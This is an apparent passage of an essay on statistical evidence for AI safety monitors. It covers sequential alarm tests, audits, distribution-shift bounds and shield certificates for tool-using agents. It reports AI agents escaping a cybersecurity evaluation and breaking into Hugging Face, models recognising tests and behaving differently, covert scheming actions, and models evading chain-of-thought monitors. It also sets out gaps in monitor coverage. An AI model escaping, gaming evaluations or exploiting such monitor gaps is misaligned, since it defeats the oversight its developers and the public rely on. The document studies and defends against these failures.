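Two misses within the first seven dangerous requests trigger the alarm, since 5 × 5 × 0.96⁵ is about 20.4. With one more catch, the evidence would be only about 19.6, and a third miss would trigger the alarm if it came within the first 47 requests.

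If the true miss rate is 5%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.041 per request on average. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so an alarm takes roughly 73 requests. The exact average is somewhat higher because the miss that triggers the alarm usually pushes the evidence past 20, but it is below 112.

The wait for an alarm depends heavily on the rate the company bets on. If the true miss rate is 2%, twice the limit, a bet on 5% tends to lose money over time and the alarm will probably never sound. The company could instead put half its stake on 5% and half on 2%, and add up the winnings. Either half can trigger the alarm alone once it has grown by a factor of 40. Detecting a true rate of 5% then takes about 89 requests, and detecting 2% takes about 940.

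A company that commits to a final check can use an alarm threshold below 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate this threshold. If monitoring continues after the final check, the false-alarm rate may exceed its limit.

### A monitor that gets worse later

A long good record can delay the alarm. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of the first 500 audited dangerous requests and 5% after that. By the 500th request, the bet on 5% will typically have shrunk from one unit to about four millionths of a unit. It then takes about 370 more requests to reach the alarm threshold of 20, instead of the 73 it would take starting from one unit.

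The company can avoid most of this delay by starting a new test at every audited request and raising an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. The false-alarm guarantee then becomes a minimum average time to a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) cites a result by Gary Lorden that this average is at least 1/α. With a threshold of 20, the average might be only 20 requests. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 requests before a false alarm, and detecting a rise to 5% then takes roughly 220 requests.

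Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that the developer recalculates as data arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every range in the sequence contains the true value. They raise an alarm when the lower end of the range for the deployed model exceeds an upper bound on its original error rate by more than a tolerance. This lets them ignore changes in the data that do little harm. In an experiment with a network that reads handwritten digits, several distortions were easy to see, but only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm.

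Their method can handle an error rate that changes over time by estimating its average since deployment. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, points out that this average responds slowly to changes after a long stable period, and suggests averaging over recent batches only.

### Random audits of unflagged requests

So far the company has had a supply of dangerous requests with known outcomes. In practice, a dangerous request that the monitor misses looks the same as a harmless one in the company's records. Staff can find false alarms by reviewing the alarms, but to find misses they also have to label a random sample of the requests that raised no alarm.

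If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 5% of those, a miss occurs once in 20,000 requests. Staff sampling all traffic at random would have to label about 73,000 requests to find 73 dangerous ones. At one a minute, that would take one person about 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the labeling would take one person about six years. Detecting a miss rate of 2% with the split bet would take roughly 13 times as long in either case.

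The company might try to save work by combining its reviewed alarms with a small audit of everything else. Suppose that among a million requests the monitor catches 950 dangerous ones and misses 50. Staff review every alarm and audit 1% of the unflagged requests, so on average they find half a miss. Dividing the misses found by the dangerous requests found gives a miss rate of about 0.05%, when the true rate is 5%. Because the audit samples only 1 in 100 unflagged requests, each miss it finds has to count as 100, as in importance sampling. The estimate is then 0% if the audit finds no misses and 9.5% if it finds one, so a single audit of this size can't distinguish a good monitor from a bad one.

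A second model can direct the audit towards suspicious requests. If it gives high scores to 2% of unflagged requests, and these include 80% of the misses, staff will find one miss for every 500 high-scoring requests they label. Among the other unflagged requests, only about one in 98,000 is a miss. Staff must still sample some of these requests, because a new kind of attack may fool both models.

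*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with a confidence sequence, using a second model's labels and a few human labels in each batch. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues note that methods that use no human labels after deployment need assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to check. As with one-off evaluations, though, a second model saves little human labelling if failures are rare and the second model wrongly flags many non-failures.

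### Harm before the alarm

Even a good audit detects a problem only after some harm has occurred. Suppose the company audits a random 1% of its traffic and the miss rate rises to 5% on the first day. By the time staff have found 73 dangerous requests, users will have sent about 7,300, and the monitor will have missed about 365 of them. Auditing 10% of traffic reduces the misses before the alarm to about 37, and staff do the same amount of labelling, only sooner. Auditing everything would reduce the misses to about four. Slow labelling increases all these numbers.

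The robot's alarm could prevent harm because it came before the arm left the workspace. An audit usually finds a missed request after the chatbot has replied. The company can then withdraw the monitor or block similar requests, but it can't take back the answer. If one answer could cause a catastrophe, the company needs a safeguard that works before the reply, such as human approval for certain subjects.

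The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the miss rate is still below 1%, because the audit may be too small or the bet badly chosen. To get positive evidence, the company can start from the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 1% and bet on a rate of 0.1%. Each catch then multiplies the evidence by about 1.009, and each miss divides it by 10. The evidence reaches 20 after 332 catches in a row, whereas a test with a fixed sample size needs 299. The betting test needs the extra 33 cases because it lets the company check the results at any time and continue after a miss.

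### Test data that have influenced the monitor

When an audit shows that the monitor has become worse, the company will retrain it and may want to test the new version on the original test set. Suppose that set has 299 dangerous requests, enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% if the monitor misses none. The first retrained version misses six. Developers add those six requests to the training data, and the second version catches all 299. If it has learned only those six wordings, its true miss rate is still about 2%.

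The earlier correction for comparing 20 versions doesn't solve this problem, because it requires the developers to settle every version before anyone looks at the results. Here the test results helped produce the second version.

A company can reuse a test set safely if it strictly limits what the developers learn from it. Suppose a separate team keeps the requests secret, reports only whether each version passed, and stops at the first pass or after 20 versions. Before each new submission, the developers know only that every earlier version failed, so their other data and their plan for responding to failures determine in advance the 20 versions they might submit. Dividing the 5% by 20 then gives a valid test, which requires 597 dangerous requests instead of 299. If the team also reports how many requests each version missed, the developers could respond differently to each number, which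 makes the list of possible versions much longer, and dividing by 20 is no longer enough.

Fresh test data for each version remove the dependence, but every new test is another chance for a bad monitor to pass. If the company doesn't know how many versions it will test, it can allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later version, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Cao and colleagues suggest the same schedule for a robot's successive runs. With no misses allowed, testing the first version requires 368 dangerous requests and testing the tenth requires 988.

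The company can use each newly sampled dangerous request for both testing and training if it records whether the current version caught the request before adding it to the training data. The bet remains fair because the version was fixed before the company drew the request. The audits then test whether every version has had a miss rate of at most 1% while in use, so an alarm doesn't show which version exceeded that rate.

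## Developers' monitors when inputs and models adapt

An audit of a deployed monitor detects a decline only after people have begun to rely on the monitor. To decide on a release, developers need evidence from tests, but the tests may not resemble conditions after release. Attackers choose inputs to get past the monitor, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a new model may leave different traces from the one used for calibration. All three problems apply to the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic used to watch AI agents in 2026. These monitors look for misalignment, which is behaviour that the developer does not intend, such as getting round a security restriction.

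### Published figures for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and began monitoring all tool use in its external deployment for misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor, and the main figures from the launch don't measure either rate.

| Test | Result for Astra | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for disallowed cyber assistance | 91.5% refused, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The model's own refusals |
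| Malicious instructions hidden in outside content | 99.79% resisted, up from 96.23% | The model's own resistance to an automated attacker |
| Simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | About half as many higher-severity flags as Sol | Misbehaviour and its detection together |

The first figure comes from an OpenAI post about preparing Astra for release, and the second from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If attempts were independent, a 99.79% resistance rate would still leave an attacker with a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. For some other attacks, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every attempt up to a given number, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would face.

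The system card also gives 95% intervals for refusals of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Including them tests more than the training attacker's prompts alone would, but they come from only one new attacker. The intervals reflect only the choice of prompts, so they don't measure how refusals would vary across new attackers.

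The number of flags in the coding simulation depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them. Astra could get 40 flags by misbehaving in 50 tasks with the same detection rate, or in 100 tasks with half the detection rate. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, that Astra misbehaves less often. However, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

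Forkast, a news site, reports that when testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the chain of thought had a recall below 11%, or a miss rate above 89%. OpenAI's deployed monitors also read the model's actions, so their miss rate could be much lower.

### Replays and real incidents

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* describes the layered monitor that OpenAI set out in October 2026. Activation probes screen the agent's activity, a second model reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines what the reviewer flags. This arrangement saves computing and reduces false alarms, but each stage adds its own misses. If each of the three misses 5% of the unsafe cases that reach it, about 14% of unsafe cases never lead to an alert. OpenAI therefore sets the probes to catch as much as possible, which gives the reviewer more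 false alarms to sort out.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on a recording of its most serious incident, in which its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that the misalignment monitors were not running during the original evaluation, and that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

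By the exact binomial bound, one success in one trial leaves a miss rate of up to 95% possible. The replay also isn't a fair trial, because OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to this incident. The replay shows that the system can detect this kind of behaviour, but it gives no useful estimate of how often it does so. The same limitation applies to an earlier OpenAI test of a monitor for long-running agents, which replayed "a small set" of settings where a model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions than the previous safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

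A real escape in September 2026 is better evidence, because the monitors were already running when it happened. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even so, a list of known incidents is biased in the monitors' favour, because it omits escapes that nobody detects. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its published incident reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

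### Samples and gaps in coverage

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Even if the reviewer recognises every unsafe case in that sample and finds none, the probes could still have missed 58, because a 5% sample would leave out all 58 about 5% of the time. The sample also doesn't reveal cases that the reviewer would miss. Activity from OpenAI's largest training runs and its staff's coding agents goes to the reviewer without passing through the probes, so the probes' misses do not affect it.

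Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic much more thinly, at a rate of only 0.2%, according to its August 2026 risk report as summarised in Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). By the same calculation, even if a sample contains no unsafe cases, the traffic could contain almost 1,500. This traffic included the incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but it publishes no percentages.

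A monitor's measured miss rate also excludes cases it never reads. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic meant for monitoring might have gone unreviewed between May and July. If unsafe actions were equally common in the unreviewed traffic, and the monitor missed 1% of the unsafe actions it did read, the overall miss rate would be about 10.9%. Better calibration could lower that rate by less than one percentage point. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

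### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, measured how often models take covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withhold or distort task-relevant information (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). Special training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the two organisations cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations might have confounded the result. In an experimental training run from the same collaboration, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

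Later models have continued in this direction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI notes that it measures a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it only when the model writes that reasoning down, so such comparisons could miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

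How much test awareness matters depends on whether it affects prompts one at a time or the whole test at once. Suppose a model recognises each prompt as a test with probability 20.6%, independently of how dangerous the prompt is, and behaves safely whenever it does. A test of 520 prompts with no failures then gives about as much evidence as one of 413, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 0.72%, which is tolerable.

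The loss is far greater if recognition changes the model's behaviour for the whole evaluation. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test, that policy limits how much evaluators can learn from any combination of results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising the evaluation at the start and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 90% chance of producing a clean result, so a clean result is at most 1.11 times as likely from a safe model, however many prompts the test has.

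Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about grading respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that how a model interprets a test's purpose may help explain the difference. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but ranking models correctly isn't enough to establish a limit on an error rate.

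A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them produces few examples of unsafe behaviour for testing the monitor. Developers can instruct the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did in most of its work on evasion, but instructed misbehaviour may leave different traces from spontaneous misbehaviour.

### The effect of a limited shift

Some assurance survives if the deployment distribution differs from the test distribution by a limited amount. Let P(x) be the probability of an unsafe case x in testing, Q(x) its probability in deployment, and m(x) the probability that the monitor misses it. Suppose that no unsafe case is more than B times as likely in deployment as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ B × P(x). Then

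miss rate in deployment = Σ Q(x) m(x) ≤ B × Σ P(x) m(x) = B × miss rate in testing.

With B = 20, a miss rate of 0.5% in testing becomes at most 10% in deployment. It reaches 10% if every case that the monitor misses becomes 20 times as common.

In the earlier example, the share of coded requests rose from 1% to 10%, and the miss rate rose from 0.11% to about 1%. Here B is 10, so the bound is 1.1%.

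The 0.5% must be an upper bound on the true miss rate in testing, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 598 cases without a miss. To support a limit of 1% in deployment with B = 20, the company would have to show a test miss rate of at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 cases without a miss. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to B.

The formula also assumes that every unsafe case in deployment had some chance of appearing in the test. If a share w of deployment cases is entirely new, the company has to allow for missing all of them, and the bound becomes

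w + (1 − w) × B × miss rate in testing.

When 5% of cases are new and B is 20 for the rest, a test miss rate of 0.5% supports only the claim that the miss rate in deployment is at most 14.5%.

### Why B is seldom known

B is the largest ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency over all unsafe cases, and attackers try to raise this ratio for the cases the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor always misses a trick that appears in one of every 10,000 test cases. Once someone shares the trick, half of all attackers might use it. B would then be at least 5,000, and even a test miss rate of 0.5% would give a vacuous bound.

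A company can't determine such a ratio from its data. If 598 test cases contain no example of the trick, the trick's probability in testing could be anywhere between zero and 0.5%, and if it is zero, no finite B exists. To estimate the other part of the ratio, the trick's probability in deployment, the company needs a sample of unsafe cases from deployment, including those the monitor missed.

Comparing broad categories is easier but can hide changes within them. For example, requests about chemistry might make up 30% of dangerous requests both in testing and in use. If those in testing are plain and those in use are disguised, the ratio for the category is 1, while the ratio for disguised requests is very large. Categories are fine enough for the bound only if the monitor's miss rate within each one stays the same from testing to use.

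When a monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions, changing the model can also change the distribution of the monitor's inputs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports a test in which OpenAI asked models to modify their chains of thought in specified ways. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. This greater control allows Astra to produce records that earlier models rarely or never produced, though it doesn't imply that a model will use it to hide anything. A B estimated for one model may therefore not hold for the next, even if users' requests stay the same.

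### Evidence that does not need i.i.d. cases

Developers can reasonably reply that they never meant to rely on a random sample. They aim to test their protections against skilled attackers, use more than one protection, and replace any that an attacker learns to defeat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes this approach. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from the sandboxes in which it trains and tests models, combines several kinds of protection, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

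An adversarial search can support a claim about attackers without a distribution over their inputs. If the searchers are at least as capable as the attackers and have as much time, their failure to find a weakness suggests that attackers would struggle to find one too. The company can test the searchers by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system. If they find 18 of 20, then with 95% confidence they would find at least 72% of weaknesses like the planted ones. This is again a finite-sample guarantee, but it depends on how closely the planted weaknesses resemble real ones. I find this assumption easier to examine than the value of B, because outsiders can inspect the planted weaknesses and propose harder ones.

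Layers help when each could stop the harm alone. A sandbox and a monitor together then fail no more often than the better of the two does on the same cases, even if they share faults. Claiming a lower failure rate than that requires evidence about how often they fail together. The stages of OpenAI's monitor could not each stop the harm alone, because the later stages mostly see only what the earlier ones pass on.

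Repeated recalibration can give a guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an attacker chooses. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced rules of this type in 2021. Suppose the monitor gives each case a danger score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold, which starts at λ. After each unsafe case, the company lowers the threshold by γ(1 − ε) if the monitor missed the case and raises it by γε if the monitor caught it. After T unsafe cases and M misses, the threshold has moved by γ(εT − M). A miss can happen only while the threshold is above zero, so the threshold never falls below −γ. Therefore

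M/T ≤ ε + (λ + γ)/(γT).

With a target ε of 1%, a starting threshold of 0.8 and steps of γ = 0.05, the monitor misses at most 2.7% of the first 1,000 unsafe cases. This bound requires no assumption about the distribution. But the company must learn the outcome of every unsafe case, including those the monitor misses, and the bound allows 27 misses, any of which might be a catastrophe. A determined attacker may also cause the threshold to fall until the monitor flags every case.

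### What a safety case has to argue

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer who cites adversarial testing in a safety case has to identify the attackers she has in mind and show that her testers were at least as capable and had comparable access and time. She should report both the attacks that failed and how often the same testers succeeded against systems with known weaknesses.

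If the case relies on several safeguards, developers have to explain which would still work if a particular one failed, and test this with that safeguard switched off or already failed. If the case relies on recalibration, they have to show that staff will find misses quickly enough and that the harm before each correction is tolerable. When a monitor is meant to prevent a single irreversible catastrophe, that harm can't be tolerable, so the case can't rely on recalibration.

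The safety case also needs a rule for when its evidence stops being valid. OpenAI accepts that evidence sufficient for one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next, and wants adversarial auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. In these audits, AI agents vary tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, so developers can also check whether the monitor detects it. A safety case could specify that when the monitored model changes, the monitor's earlier test results no longer count until a new audit supports them. This would be expensive for a company that releases several models a year, but otherwise the company would have to argue that the new model's unsafe behaviour resembles the old one's.

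### A certificate for any model behind a fixed shield

Baheri and Wei (2026) make no assumptions about the model in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They place a shield between an agent and its tools that permits some calls in each situation and blocks the rest. Their certificate bounds the probability that any agent behind the shield causes a specified irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls.

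Engineers first describe each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files or is in a protected directory. The combination of facts is the state. The theorem then needs the following assumptions:

- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the call, whatever happened earlier and whichever model made the call.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
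- The agent can always stop safely by handing control to a person.
- Engineers know every state that each call could lead to, though not the probabilities.

The probabilities come from logs. For each combination of state and call, the engineers use the first n logged outcomes, with n fixed before they see the data. If k next states are possible and there are R combinations with uncertain outcomes, then with confidence 1 − δ the estimated probabilities for every combination differ from the true ones by a total of at most

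β = √( (2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) ).

For two possible outcomes, 100 combinations, 1,000 logged uses and 95% confidence, β is about 0.129. Half of β can move from the safer outcome's probability to the riskier one's. If the riskier outcome occurs in 1% of logged uses, the calculation uses a probability of 7.4%. With 10,000 logged uses, it would use 3.0%. A combination with too few logged uses could have any probabilities for its possible outcomes.

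The calculation works backwards from the last call. At each state it assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous permitted call and that the outcome probabilities are the worst ones compatible with the logs. Let V(s, j) be the resulting bound on the probability of harm from state s with j calls left. It is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 after a safe stop, and otherwise

V(s, j) = the largest expected value of V(next state, j − 1) over permitted calls and compatible probabilities.

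The bound covers the worst possible agent, so the certificate needs no B for the model's behaviour, and a company can replace the model without recalculating the bound. An agent that recognises tests or follows an attacker's instructions can still make only the permitted calls.

Baheri and Wei checked the theorem on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built shields from 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, and the true worst-case risk stayed below the certificate every time. With 12,000 logged episodes, the certificates averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%, so the method is conservative. One shield blocked about half of the available moves.

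Their second test used a simulated file system, with logs from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never approached either of the two routes to harm. One shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time with this shield in place. The new shield blocked both routes because the logs were not enough to rule them out. Doing so meant blocking 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

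The scripted agent and three small Qwen models, with each model at two randomness settings, then ran 150 tasks per setup behind this shield. Some of the models caused harm in most of their tasks without the shield, up to 84.7%. No harm occurred in the 1,050 tasks run with it, which bounds the average harm rate at 0.29% with 95% confidence. The shield also raised one model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped after the shield blocked its call.

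The most important assumption is the one about what determines the next state. Baheri and Wei tested whether outcomes also depended on the previous state and found no sign that they did. When they removed one important fact from the state description, the test showed clear signs of dependence. They stress that such a test can refute a description but cannot prove it adequate. They also show that if the outcome probabilities can vary with history by a total of η, the bound over T calls rises by up to Tη/2. Over the file system's ten calls, a variation of 0.01 could raise the bound by 5 percentage points, as much as the whole risk budget in that experiment. The largest variation they measured was 0.08, which was within the range of chance but could raise the bound by 40 points if it were real.

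An agent that makes thousands of calls would need a much more exact description. The certificate also stops applying when the environment changes, for example when a software update alters what a call can do or someone at the other end adapts to the particular model.

The method suits harms that software can recognise exactly, such as deleting a protected file. To detect help with weapons, a learned monitor would have to supply one of the true-or-false facts. Whenever the monitor missed such help, the shield would treat an unsafe state as safe, so the developer would again need to know the monitor's miss rate in deployment.
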